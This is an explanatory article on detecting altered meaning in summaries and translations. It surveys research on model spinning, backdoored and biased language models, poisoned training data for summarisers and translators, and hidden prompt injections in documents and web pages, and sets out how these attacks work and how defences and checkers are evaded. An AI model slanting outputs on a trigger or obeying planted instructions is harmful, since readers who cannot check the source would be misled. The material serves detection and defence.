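# Detecting altered meaning in summaries and translations

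## Why altered meaning is hard to see when many outputs are acceptable

A summary restates a text in fewer words, and a translation restates it in another language. People use them when they don't have time to read the original or don't know its language, so the readers most affected by a change of meaning are usually the least able to notice it. Detecting altered meaning involves comparing the output with the original and judging whether a reader would understand the same thing from both.

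The source is the text that someone summarises or translates. Its acceptable set contains every output that a competent, honest writer could produce from it for a given purpose. An alteration is any change of meaning between source and output, intended or not. Semantic manipulation is a deliberate change in what the reader will think the source means, made so that the output still looks acceptable. Alterations are hard to see mainly because the acceptable set is large.

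### One right answer, or billions

A short source might read, "Nine pumps at the plant were tested and two failed. The operator says both have been replaced. The inspector has not retested them."

When a task has one right answer, a checker (any automatic method that scores or flags outputs for altered meaning) can find errors by comparing each output with that answer. For example, if two pumps failed, an output that gives the number as three is wrong. A one-sentence summary, however, can be written in many acceptable ways. One writer might offer "Two of nine pumps failed, and the replacements the operator reports have had no retest by the inspector." Another might prefer "The inspector has yet to check the units that, the operator says, took the place of both faulty machines." These summaries share little wording and neither is misleading, so a difference from the expected summary does not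 prove an error.

The range of acceptable outputs matters for security as well as for grading. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, point out that some tasks, such as labelling each word of a sentence with its part of speech, have a single correct output. On these tasks, tampering that changes a correct output makes it wrong, so the tampering shows up as mistakes. Where many outputs are valid, a tampered model's output can differ from an untampered model's and still be correct. This makes possible what they call model spinning, in which an adversary trains a model to slant its output whenever the source contains a chosen word, the trigger.

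In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to count the correct translations of ordinary sentences. Their annotators took 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, and entered interchangeable English renderings phrase by phrase, such as "premier", "PM" or "head of government" for "prime minister". Software then combined the renderings into full sentences. Because the choices multiply, ten phrases with ten renderings each give ten billion sentences. With all annotators' work pooled, the median was about 21 billion translations for an Arabic sentence and 26 billion for a Chinese one. Some of these are clumsy English, so the counts are slightly too high.

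Even so, the lists were incomplete. When Dreyer and Marcu checked them against translations that other people had made independently, they had to edit about 19 words in every 100 for Arabic, and 34 for Chinese, to match the nearest entry. About half of those edits were trivial, such as an optional "the", or "this" in place of "that". But by their figures, an evaluator who tried to list every acceptable translation and check outputs against the list would spend two hours or more per sentence and still reject some acceptable translations. Summaries can also differ in what they leave out.

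### Three outputs from the pump report

Now consider three summaries of the pump source that all read well.

- Output A: "Two of nine pumps failed, and the replacements passed a retest."
- Output B: "Two of nine pumps failed, and both have been replaced."
- Output C: "Seven of nine pumps passed, and the operator says the other two have been replaced."

Output A contains unsupported content because it reports a successful retest that does not appear in the source. It also contradicts the source, which states that the inspector has not done a retest. A summary that named the pumps' manufacturer would also be unsupported, but it would not contradict the source, which gives no manufacturer.

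Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a simple test for this in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The test is whether an ordinary reader would agree with the statement if it began with "According to the source". "According to the source, the replacements passed a retest" clearly fails this test.

The test is applied to one claim at a time. A claim is a single statement from the output that a person can check on its own. For Rashkin and colleagues, "He was 25 years old" does not qualify, because a reader can't tell who was 25, or when. The second half of output B likewise has to be reworded as something like "both pumps that failed the test at the plant have been replaced" before anyone checks it. The test checks only whether the source supports the claim. If the inspector had in fact retested the pumps this morning, output A would be true but would still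 misreport its source.

Output B changes certainty or attribution. The source reports the replacement as something the operator says, while the output states it as fact. Output A also does this, since "the replacements" assumes that there are some, but it has a larger fault too. Whether B counts as faithful depends on how we define entailment, the relation that holds when a reader of the source would conclude that a statement is true. NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) gives the standard definition, under which one text entails another if a person reading the first would infer that the second is most likely true. This definition is based on what people typically infer and is much weaker than logical proof.

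By that definition, B does rather well. In *Did It Happen?*, de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) showed news sentences to ten online workers each and asked whether the event described had happened or would happen. Trained annotators had already labelled the same sentences under instructions to go by the wording alone. In 78 sentences, the event appeared only as something someone said or reported, so the annotators had marked it as unknown. The online workers treated it as settled in 73 of those 78. Readers who see that a company said its chairman resigned mostly conclude that he resigned.

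That result explains why people miss B, but it is a weak justification for writing B. The workers saw single news sentences without context, and de Marneffe and colleagues themselves stress how much depends on trust in the speaker. A plant operator describing its own repairs has a stake in the matter. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) proposes changing the standard definition, which asks only whether a typical reader would draw the inference, to ask whether the reader would be *justified* in drawing it. Under that definition, B's second claim depends on the operator's credibility, about which the source gives no information. To catch B, an evaluator therefore has to check both whether an event appears in the source and who vouches for it.

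Output C is harder to judge. Seven pumps did pass, and the operator does say that the other two have been replaced, but C leads with the good news and doesn't mention that the retest is missing. This is slant by selection. Slant is a shift in one direction through selection, emphasis, certainty or tone, and it may involve no false statement.

C can mislead because readers draw conclusions from what a text leaves out. Korman and colleagues give the example of a report that most of the passengers in a crash survived. Readers infer that some died, because a writer who knew that everyone had lived would have said so. Someone reading C may similarly assume that the summary would mention it if the replacements were still unchecked. The inference is weaker here, since everybody knows that summaries leave things out, and how much the omission matters depends on the reader's purpose. It makes no difference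 to a storekeeper counting spare pumps, but an engineer about to rely on the two new pumps would miss the one fact that should make her wait. A checker that looks in the source for support for each claim in the output will pass C every time, so finding the omission requires starting from the source and checking what the output leaves out.

### What a checker has to go on

The oldest automatic approach compares the output with a reference, a human-written summary or translation of the same text, without using the source. The assumption is that a good output will resemble the reference. ROUGE, a family of scores based on shared words and phrases, is the usual tool for summaries. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) found it in 79% of the recent summarisation papers they surveyed.

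They also tested the assumption by scoring human summaries against other human summaries of the same document. They used the version of ROUGE that rewards shared words in the same order, and the average scores for three collections were between 25 and 29 out of 100. Scores this low would suggest that the summaries had mostly failed, even though people had written them properly.

In the pump example, suppose the reference is the first accurate summary above, which begins "Two of nine pumps failed". Nine of the eleven words in output A, the false summary, appear in the reference in the same order, compared with four of the nineteen words in the other accurate summary, about the units and the faulty machines. A checker that counts shared words would therefore score the false summary much higher.

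A newer approach uses an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to assess an output. The prompt may contain the source, the output and a question such as whether the source supports each claim. Casola and colleagues found that about two thirds of such uses involve no reference, so the assessment doesn't depend on a reference's arbitrary wording. The assessment still comes from a single model, which can make errors of its own.

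Two rates measure how well a checker works: the hit rate, which is the share of altered outputs it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of faithful outputs it flags. Suppose a checker flags 45 of 50 altered summaries and 30 of 300 faithful ones. Its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Neither rate means much without the other, because a checker that flags everything has a perfect hit rate. How far to trust a single flag also depends on how common alterations are. When many outputs are acceptable, it is harder to raise the hit rate without also raising the false-alarm rate. A checker strict enough to flag every odd phrasing will also flag many faithful outputs, while a more tolerant one may let output C through.

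### Error or manipulation

An output can show that meaning changed, but it seldom shows why. The same Output B could come from an editor short of space, a language model that tends to drop "the operator says", or someone paid by the operator. Evidence of intention usually has to come from outside the output.

On 30 August 2012, Egypt's president, Mohamed Morsi, spoke in Arabic at a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Tehran. He praised "the revolution in Syria against its oppressive regime", according to *Bahrain seeks apology from Iran over speech*, an Agence France-Presse report in Hürriyet Daily News. The delegation from Syria, an ally of Iran, walked out. Viewers of Iranian state television reportedly heard the Persian interpreter say "Bahrain" where Morsi had said "Syria". Iran had been criticising Bahrain's monarchy for its crackdown on Shia protesters. Bahrain lodged a formal protest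 on 1 September, saying that the substitution had occurred several times. For example, Egypt Independent reported that Morsi's "Palestinian and Syrian nations" became "the Palestinian and Bahraini nations".

Compared with the speech, this is unsupported content as clear as that in output A. But a viewer who didn't know Arabic had little reason to suspect it, because Bahrain had seen an uprising and the sentence made sense. Other changes were closer to the acceptable outputs. Egypt Independent also reported that "Arab Spring" became "Islamist Awakening". *Iran Spins Morsi Visit* (Akbari, 2012) notes that Iranian officials called the uprisings the "Islamic Awakening", so an interpreter might have used a similar phrase out of habit. As in output C, the official news agency left out the harsh words on Syria altogether and wrote of "massive changes and developments", according to the Los Angeles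 Times article *Egypt president criticized Syria; Iranian viewers hear ‘Bahrain’* (2012).

The swap may not have been deliberate. The head of Iran's state media called it a verbal mistake on a single channel, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Bahrain slams Iran over Morsy speech translation*. *Bahrain demands Iran apology over Morsi mistranslation*, in Iran Times, gives his account some support, reporting that Agence France-Presse had verified that another Iranian channel, IRINN, used the official interpretation, which did name Syria. A state determined to hide the word would probably not have broadcast it on another channel.

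The repetition makes a slip of the tongue harder to believe. A listener quoted by Reuters said the name was changed whenever Morsi said "Syria", and each change suited the government's line. Akbari also describes a leaked ministry memo, dated four days before the speech, that banned the media from publishing "devilish comments" on Egypt, Bahrain and Syria. Some caution is warranted because the memo surfaced on opposition websites. As Akbari describes it, the memo told the media what to leave out, which is a smaller step than ordering them to replace one country's name with another's.

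Deliberate substitution seems the more likely explanation, mainly because of the repetition, but the reports do not prove it. The head of state media conceded that the interpreter had said the wrong country. The dispute was over the motive, and the evidence on that came from other channels, other sentences of the speech and a memo. A viewer could not have found any of that evidence in the one sentence about Bahrain.

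## How an adversary hides a change among acceptable outputs

The Persian interpreter could change what viewers heard because every word of the speech passed through one person. A language model that summarises or translates is in the same position, and several people can affect what it writes. Suppose the company that runs the pump plant wants readers to see something like output C, which leads with the seven pumps that passed and doesn't mention the missing retest. The company, or someone working for it, could influence the output at four points.

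| Point of entry | What the adversary must control | What an evaluator would see |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The training process, or a finished model that other people download | Ordinary outputs for most texts, and slanted ones when the trigger appears |
| The training data | Some of the examples from which someone else trains a model | The bad examples, if the evaluator has the data; otherwise only the model's behaviour |
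| The service's instructions | The standing directions that reach the model with every text | A slant that weakens or disappears when the same model runs without them |
| The source document | Some of the text that the model will read | A slant in outputs from that document only, and perhaps the planted text itself |

Changing a summarising service's instructions takes the least work. Whoever runs the service writes these instructions, often called a system prompt, in ordinary language, and no training is necessary. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on training data in which the attacker instructs a capable model to write slanted examples, for instance by describing a politician negatively. The attacker then removes the instruction from the examples, and a victim who trains a model on them gives it the same slant. A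 company that runs the service can skip the training and leave the instruction in place. Outside evaluators usually can't read the instructions, which leave no trace in the model or the source document, so the evidence has to come from the outputs.

### Two objectives at once

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov introduced model spinning, an attack that tampers with a model's training. Earlier attacks of this type, known as backdoors, made a model produce a fixed wrong output, such as a wrong label for an image or a set phrase in a translation, whenever a trigger appeared in the input.

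When a text contains the trigger, a spun model must still do its task well, so that the summary fits the article, but its output must also pass a second test chosen by the adversary. In most of the experiments, the output had to be rated positive by a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative. In others, it had to be insulting or support the idea of "success".

In classification tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, only one output is correct, so the objective of doing the task accurately conflicts with the adversary's objective. If the adversary wants a positive label for every product review that mentions a certain company, then whenever such a review is negative, the model must either label it incorrectly or fail to produce the label the adversary wants.

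Summarising usually allows both. Output C contains nothing false and sounds fairly positive. If the plant's name were the trigger, a spun model would only have to produce more summaries like C and fewer that mention the inspector. For other plants, it would write as before.

To get this result, the training balances four aims. The model should do its task on texts both with and without the trigger. It should pass the adversary's test on texts with the trigger and fail it on texts without, so that the slant appears only where the adversary wants it. The training uses the classifier's output instead of a collection of slanted summaries, so the adversary can target a new politician or product even though nobody has written thousands of flattering summaries about it.

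Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov varied the weight on each aim and showed how much the aims conflict, even in summarising. When they dropped the last two aims, nearly every output with the trigger passed the sentiment test, but ROUGE-1, the ROUGE score for single shared words, fell from about 42 to below 2 because the model was producing positive words instead of summaries. With almost all the weight on the task, ROUGE-1 stayed at 41.9 but the slant disappeared. An adversary therefore has to compromise between the slant and the quality of the summary. The same trade-off limits an adversary who wants to evade their detection test, which inserts candidate names into texts and measures how much the outputs change.

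### What model spinning achieved

The main experiment used BART-base, a summariser with 140 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training), and XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with short summaries. Software replaced a name in each test article with the trigger word "Bolshevik". The table compares an untampered model with a spun one on texts containing the trigger. For translation, it gives BLEU, a score similar to ROUGE that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference.

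| Task and second test | Quality score, untampered → spun | Outputs that pass the second test, untampered → spun |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, positive | ROUGE-1: 41.7 → 40.2 | 41.2% → 65.3% |
| Summary, toxic | ROUGE-1: 41.7 → 40.3 | 31.3% → 48.9% |
| Summary, supports "success" | ROUGE-1: 41.7 → 38.8 | 14.6% → 43.4% |
| German to English, chosen sentiment | BLEU: 39.4 → 32.1 | 31.2% → 53.6% |
| Russian to English, chosen sentiment | BLEU: 29.7 → 25.2 | 34.5% → 48.1% |

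When the model was spun toward positive summaries, the share of positive outputs on articles with the trigger rose by 24 percentage points, while the ROUGE score fell by only 1.5 points. On articles without the trigger, the spun model's ROUGE score was 41.9 and 40.3% of its summaries were positive. Both figures were almost the same as the untampered model's, so an evaluator who tested the spun model on ordinary news would find nothing wrong.

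One test article was about the Scottish town of Livingston and the waste heaps left by its shale mines. A model spun towards positive sentiment wrote of "a strong sense of optimism about the future". A model spun towards negative sentiment wrote that people there were disappointed by a lack of progress in mining. Both summaries had higher ROUGE-1 scores (37.3 and 35.7) than the untampered model's neutral summary (32.1).

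This is good evidence that ROUGE misses spin, but weaker evidence that spun summaries are acceptable. A single article is unlikely to support both optimism and disappointment as its main point. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov require only that a spun output be plausible given the topic, and accept that it may be untrue. Many of their examples would probably fail the "According to the source" test, which output C passes. They showed that a model can acquire a slant with little loss of word overlap, but they didn't measure how many of the slanted summaries were faithful, and they left testing whether readers believe the summaries to later work.

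The attack also failed on about a third of the articles containing the trigger, whose summaries were still not positive. Some articles are too grim for a coherent positive summary. Success also depended on where the trigger appeared in the article and which trigger was used. The gain in positive outputs ranged from 8 points for "David Attenborough" to almost 30 for "Mozilla". On Newsroom, a collection from 38 news publishers, the gain was only 2.5 points.

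On a set of patents, the attack had a side effect that an evaluator could have noticed. When the trigger was absent, the spun model's summaries were positive only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for the untampered model. Presumably, the training had pushed too hard against positive outputs on ordinary texts.

An adversary has less room to hide a change in a translation than in a summary, as the larger falls in BLEU suggest. A summariser can change the tone by choosing which facts to include, but a translator is supposed to carry over all of them. The adversary is left mainly with the choice of words, and in a short text one changed word can alter the meaning. In one example, the translation has rangers searching for "a disgraced lion" instead of an escaped one. Nothing in the original sentence corresponds to "disgraced", so a bilingual reader could point to the error.

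But some of the loss in BLEU comes from the experimental set-up. The translation models and the sentiment classifier split words into different units, which lost some content, and the trigger was placed at random positions in the training texts. An adversary with more resources might reduce this loss.

### Larger models since 2021

These were small models even in 2021. The translators had about 75 million parameters each, and the largest summariser tested had 406 million. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expected bigger models to give the adversary better results, but their comparison only partly supports this. The larger summariser wrote better summaries overall, but its gain in positive outputs was about 20 points, compared with about 25 for the smaller one.

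More recent work has moved to large language models and triggers defined by meaning. Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations in which the adversary builds and distributes the model, and so can use as much slanted training data as it likes. They compared backdoors triggered by a topic, such as any question about a certain politician, with backdoors triggered by particular words. Both types mostly left the model's general ability intact, which makes them hard to notice in standard benchmarks. Topic-based backdoors were generally better at producing negative answers, and both types had trouble producing positive ones.

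Das and colleagues also tried two ways of removing the slant without knowing the trigger. One retrains the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. The other runs a trusted model alongside it and substitutes the trusted model's words where the suspect model assigns its own words unusually high probability. Both reduced the slant, but with either a substantial drop in general ability or a lot of extra computing. The second also assumes that the defender already has a trustworthy model.

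The experiments used open-ended answers, where a model can write almost anything about a politician. A summariser has to follow a source, so slanting its output may be harder, but these results don't show how much harder.

An adversary can also exploit the length of a summary. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes a summariser that writes several times more than the user requested when a trigger appears. The trigger can be an ordinary word such as "Briefly", and many of its synonyms also work, so honest users set it off by accident. The summaries are meant to be fluent and faithful, and the harm is the cost of the extra text. A checker that only compares claims with the source would not flag such summaries, but a simple length limit would.

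### Poisoned training data for summarisers

An adversary who can't train the victim's model may still be able to alter it by poisoning its training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a spun summariser to summarise articles containing the trigger, discarded the summaries that were poor or not positive enough, and added the remaining 79,960 to 204,045 normal training examples. A clean model trained on this mixture gave positive summaries 53.7% of the time when the trigger appeared. This was about half the gain from spinning the model directly, even though more than a quarter of the training examples were poisoned.

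In a test where a victim downloads a spun summariser and trains it further on clean data, 44.8% of the retrained model's outputs were positive, less than 4 points above the untampered model. Further training on trusted examples appears to remove most of this slant, at least in a small model.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, used a blunter attack that needs no trigger. They trained three summarisers on 2,000 examples each, after replacing the summaries of the 50 to 1,000 examples that most influenced the model with versions that reversed the sentiment or added abusive language. Reversing 5% of the summaries changed little, while reversing 30% strongly skewed all three models. The poisoned models also copied whole sentences from the source instead of rephrasing it, as they had before. The study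 did not test any defences.

Anyone who has the source can easily catch reversed sentiment. In the source text of an example from the same researchers' later work, an earthquake kills at least 47 people and thousands spend the night outdoors in freezing temperatures. In the poisoned model's summary, the survivors enjoy "outdoor camping experiences".

The later paper *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) adds a much subtler aim, called representational bias. The poisoned summaries change how groups of people are portrayed, for instance by showing men as leaders more often or by altering a word about someone's competence. A language model made each edit under instructions to change only a few words and keep the length and wording close to the original. The edits need not change the sentiment or the facts, though some do. A swapped pronoun can be a plain error, but a change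 from "experienced" to "capable" could pass as an editor's choice.

Their defence for someone who has the training data works in two steps. It first estimates how much each training example influenced the model and keeps the most influential fifth. It then checks those examples for signs of tampering. For representational bias, the sign is that negative or harmful descriptions appear near some groups' names far more often than near others'. With 10% of the data poisoned, 86% to 90% of the examples it flagged for this bias were poisoned, across nine models. The published hit rate was between 84% and 88%.

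That hit rate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Only 71% to 78% of the examples poisoned in this way were among the most influential fifth, and the second step checks only that fifth. If the published rate covers only the examples that reached the second step, the defence found roughly 60% to 69% of the total. The check also looks for negative descriptions, but a collection of summaries that repeatedly casts men as leaders can be biased without any, so the defence may perform even worse on the subtlest edits.

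An adversary who knows about the defence can weaken it. When the researchers spread poisoned examples evenly across high, medium and low influence, the defence's average hit rate over all the attacks fell from 90% to 74%. The defence can partly reverse the effect of the examples it does find by training the model away from them. This removed the slanted portrayal in 82% to 84% of cases with almost no change in ROUGE.

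Thota and Nilizadeh propose a different test for someone who has only the finished model. The evaluator makes small changes to a document's opening sentences, such as swapping in a synonym or a look-alike letter, and measures how much more often the summary then omits those sentences. Untampered models averaged 3.0 on their scale. Models with 10% poisoned data scored 8.2 for reversed sentiment and 8.7 for toxic content, and a threshold of 7.5 separated all the poisoned models from the clean ones. For representational bias, a subtler attack, they report only that the scores followed the same trend. Because the margin at 10% is thin, the test might not catch that attack. A high score would indicate that a model is fragile, but not which way its summaries lean.

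### Poisoned training data for translators

Attacks on translation systems have mostly aimed at one phrase or name. Xu (2020), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can do this just by corrupting web pages, because developers collect pairs of translated sentences from the web. The attacks succeeded more than half the time even when the poisoned pairs made up 0.006% of the training data, which would be 600 pairs in a collection of ten million.

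Developers also train translation models on text in a single language, which another model translates back into the source language to create new sentence pairs. *Putting words into the system's mouth* (2021) shows that an adversary can poison this text as well, but describes this as the harder attack because the planted words have to survive the extra translation step. The attack exploits the tendency of translation models to leave some words out.

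These attacks depend more on rarity than on the variety of acceptable translations. The system translates almost everything normally and makes a definite error when the attacker's chosen phrase appears. A bilingual evaluator who saw that sentence could recognise the error, but a random sample of outputs would probably not include it.

### Text inside the source document

The last point of entry is open to anyone who writes something that a model will later read, even though the adversary doesn't choose the model or the reader's request. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) makes this point about academic peer review, where authors can't control what a reviewer types into a language model but do control the paper the reviewer uploads. They can hide instructions in that paper. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

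In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) gave translation systems a question to translate, together with an instruction to answer it instead. The simplest version put a one-line instruction before the question. A language model then judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else.

| Type of system | Translations, without attack | Translations, with attack | Answers, with attack |
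|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 92% | 48% | 46% |
| Language models trained further for translation | 93% | 65% | 26% |
| Commercial online translators | 91% | 76% | 14% |

The commercial systems resisted best, but a version of the attack that imitated a finished translation followed by a new task brought them down to 49%. When the attack was wrapped in a software data format, the systems tended to produce confused text that was neither a good translation nor an answer. These results are for 2024 systems. The attack is obvious to an evaluator with the source, who would see at once that a question had become an answer, but a reader who didn't know the source language might take the answer for a translated statement.

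The correct output in this test is a translation of the whole text, including the planted instruction. If the instruction is missing, the translation is wrong. The same omission doesn't reveal a problem in a summary, because a good summary of the pump report would also leave out a stray line addressed to a language model. If that line was an instruction to leave out the retest too, the result could be output C.

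An adversary can also affect a summary without giving any instruction. In a 2024 study, Thota and Nilizadeh exploited lead bias, the tendency of summarisers to rely on a text's opening sentences, to make a chosen opening sentence disappear from the summary. Summaries by the chatbot GPT-3.5 normally included the opening sentences of news stories 93% of the time. This fell to 37% after the researchers replaced important words with versions in look-alike characters, which a human reader would hardly notice. For Claude Sonnet, it fell from 91% to 65%. These chatbots are now old, and newer ones may cope better. A summary altered this way needn't contain any false claim, and an evaluator would see only an omission.

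Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions and confirmed about 15,300 on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most came from a small number of recurring templates. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, and many of the others were hidden with visual tricks. The count includes instructions with all sorts of aims, so it doesn't show how many were meant to slant a summary.

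Whether such an instruction works depends partly on what the reader asks for. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites success rates as high as 98.6% for hidden instructions, but in the author's own informal test they had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. This single test suggests a precaution but doesn't show that it works. A reader who asks specifically whether anyone has retested the replacement pumps may get the answer that a general summary leaves out.

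Hidden instructions leave evidence in the document. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool that searches documents for instructions concealed from human readers, and reports a very low false-alarm rate. Finding such an instruction gives an evaluator evidence of intent that a slanted summary alone could not provide. Finding none does not rule out manipulation, because the plant's owner could get a similar summary without hidden instructions by opening the report with the seven pumps that passed and leaving the retest to the last page.

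## Deciding what the output must preserve

The evaluator will notice that the retest is missing from output C only if they start from the source. So before reading any output, the evaluator writes a key-content list of the points an output must convey.

### Making a key-content list

A point belongs on the list if losing or changing it could change what the reader does. The evaluator therefore has to settle who will read the output, what they will use it for and how long it can be. Suppose the pump summary is for the engineer who is about to rely on the two new pumps, and it can be up to 20 words long. The list has three points:

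1. Two of the nine pumps failed the test.
2. The operator says that both have been replaced.
3. The inspector has not retested them.

The second point includes the words "the operator says" because without them the list would state the replacement as a fact, which is output B's mistake, and B would then pass.

Qualifiers need the same care, since summarisers often drop them. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (2025) describes an analysis of almost 5,000 AI summaries of scientific papers. One summary turned the finding that a diabetes drug was "better than placebo" into an endorsement of an "effective and safe treatment". Telling the models to stay faithful to the source made such overgeneralisations about twice as likely. Models released since then may do better, but asking for accuracy is a poor substitute for checking specific points.

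The evaluator can test whether the list of points to preserve fits the length by writing a summary that covers them all. "Two of nine pumps failed, and the replacements the operator reports have had no retest by the inspector" does this in 18 words. A six-word headline can't fit all three points, so its list might contain only the missing retest, as in "No retest yet after pump failures." The list also depends on the reader, since a storekeeper counting spare pumps needs only the reported replacements.

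In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, a study released in September 2026, Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, of Georgetown University and the University of Washington, used what amounts to a key-content list. They made two 25-second animated videos in which a car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, and identified 19 central details. ChatGPT and Gemini each summarised both videos five times. According to Volný's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, an article on a Czech web portal, they were told to include everything important and write at least 300 words. The summaries still left out 51.6% of the central details on average, and Techno-Science reports that 19 of the 20 didn't mention the collision.

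These figures don't show how often models omit central points from written sources, because the models had to interpret a video first. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* reports that some summaries stated that there was no pedestrian, so at least some of the omissions probably came from failing to recognise what was on the screen.

A key-content list depends on the judgement of whoever writes it. If the plant's operator commissions the evaluation and supplies the list, it may leave out the retest. Someone who answers to the readers should write the list, and the evaluator should publish it with the results so others can dispute it. Volný suggests checking for the main event, the people involved, the order of events and the outcome, which is a reasonable start for any report of an incident.

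### Error types for summaries

The list helps an evaluator find what is missing or changed. The evaluator also needs a way to describe errors in the output's statements. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) divides factual errors into seven types. The table applies them to the pump report.

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
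|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | "The operator says both have been repaired." |
| Entity | Who or what takes part, or a detail about them | "The inspector says both have been replaced." |
| Circumstance | The time, place, manner or degree of certainty | "Two of nine pumps may have failed." |
| Reference | What a pronoun or similar expression refers to | "The operator says both have been replaced. It has not retested them." |
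| Linking | The order of events, or the cause of one | "Two pumps failed because the inspector had not retested them." |
| Outside content | The source doesn't contain the information | "The two pumps were ten years old." |
| Grammar | The sentence is too broken to have a clear meaning | "Pumps the operator two failed replaced." |

An annotator could call output A's successful retest a predicate error, because it contradicts the source, or outside content, because the source doesn't contain it. Annotators often disagree about the type of error even when they agree that a sentence is wrong. When three annotators labelled the sentences of 2,250 machine-written news summaries, 91% of the individual judgements on whether a sentence was factual matched the majority. Among sentences that all three considered wrong, only 74% of the judgements on the type of error did. The types help annotators know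 what to look for, but an evaluator shouldn't read much into a small difference between the counts for two types.

Output B states the operator's claim as fact. The closest type is a circumstance error, since Pagnoni and colleagues include modality, which covers whether something is certain or only possible. Their definition doesn't include who vouches for a statement, so a careful annotator could still mark B as correct. Under the second point on the engineer's list, B is clearly an error.

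Output C doesn't fit any of the types. The annotators judged each sentence in a summary, so they couldn't record omissions. Pagnoni and colleagues call their typology complete because only about 1% of the errors fell outside it, but that applies only to errors in what a summary states.

Some newer checkers have the same gap. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) give an LLM judge the source, one sentence of the output and a set of error definitions, and ask it to explain its verdict. They used the FRANK annotations to test the judge. Nothing in this setup would lead the judge to flag C.

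Omissions like C's can change decisions. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or a language model's summaries of them. Summary readers said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for review readers. In the article's example, the summary of a headlamp review praised the lamp but left out the complaints about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port. The summaries may also have changed the tone of what they kept, so omission may not explain the whole difference.

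### Error types for translations

Evaluators of translations usually use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two European Union research projects, and adapt it to their own needs. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) presents a widely applicable version for news and other general text. Professional translators marked the exact words in the output that contained each error, called the error span, and gave each error a type and a severity.

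The error types that matter most for altered meaning are accuracy errors. A mistranslation misrepresents the source, an omission leaves out some of its content, and an addition includes information that the source lacks. A fourth type of accuracy error is text left in the original language. The other main groups of errors involve fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats.

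Annotators judge severity separately. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent or important place. A minor error is noticeable but wouldn't mislead anyone. Annotators can also mark something as neutral if they would have written it differently but don't consider it wrong.

Omission is easier to define for a translation than for a summary, because a translation is supposed to include everything. The next table shows the result of treating each of the three pump outputs as a full translation, and compares it with FRANK and the engineer's list.

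| Output | FRANK type | MQM accuracy errors | Points on the engineer's list that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Predicate or outside content | Mistranslation of the retest; omission of "the operator says" | 2 and 3 |
| B | Circumstance, if the annotator counts attribution | Omission of "the operator says" and of the last sentence | 2 and 3 |
| C | None | Omission of the last sentence | 3 |

MQM counts C's missing sentence as an error, but it has no error type for C's other fault, leading with the good news. It can also miss subtler slant. If a translator always chooses the harsher of two acceptable words, an annotator may mark each choice as neutral, and neutral marks don't affect the score.

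An omission or addition also doesn't show that a translator was dishonest. In the Chinese-to-English translations studied by Freitag and colleagues, professional human translators lost more points to omissions than the machines did (0.65 per segment compared with 0.51). They also lost more to additions in both language pairs in the study. Freitag and colleagues suggest that human translators sometimes give up a little accuracy to make a text read better.

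Asking annotators to point to errors seems to keep them from penalizing unusual but correct wording. For one of the English-to-German translations in the study, linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could. The raters in the original translation competition ranked this paraphrase last of ten. Professional translators who marked errors using MQM ranked it third, behind two other human translations and ahead of every machine translation. A separate group of professionals who gave only an overall score also ranked it third, so much of the improvement probably came from the professionals' expertise.

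### How a smooth alteration can outscore a faithful translation

To compare translations, Freitag and colleagues convert errors into points, so lower scores are better. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add 0.1. Neutral marks add nothing. Raters mark at most five errors in a segment, which is usually a sentence or two, and a segment too garbled to mark gets 25 points. The final score is the average over all segments.

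Suppose the pump report is in another language and two translators put it into English, with each sentence as a segment.

- Smooth version: "Nine pumps at the plant were tested and two failed. The operator says both have been replaced. The inspector has retested them."
- Clumsy version: "In the plant one has nine pumps tested and two of it have failed. The operator says that both is exchanged. The inspector has them not again tested."

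The smooth version has one major error, the missing "not". The clumsy version has six minor ones: "one has", the word order after it, "two of it", "is", "exchanged" and the word order of the last sentence.

| Version | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, altered | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Clumsy, faithful | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2.00 |

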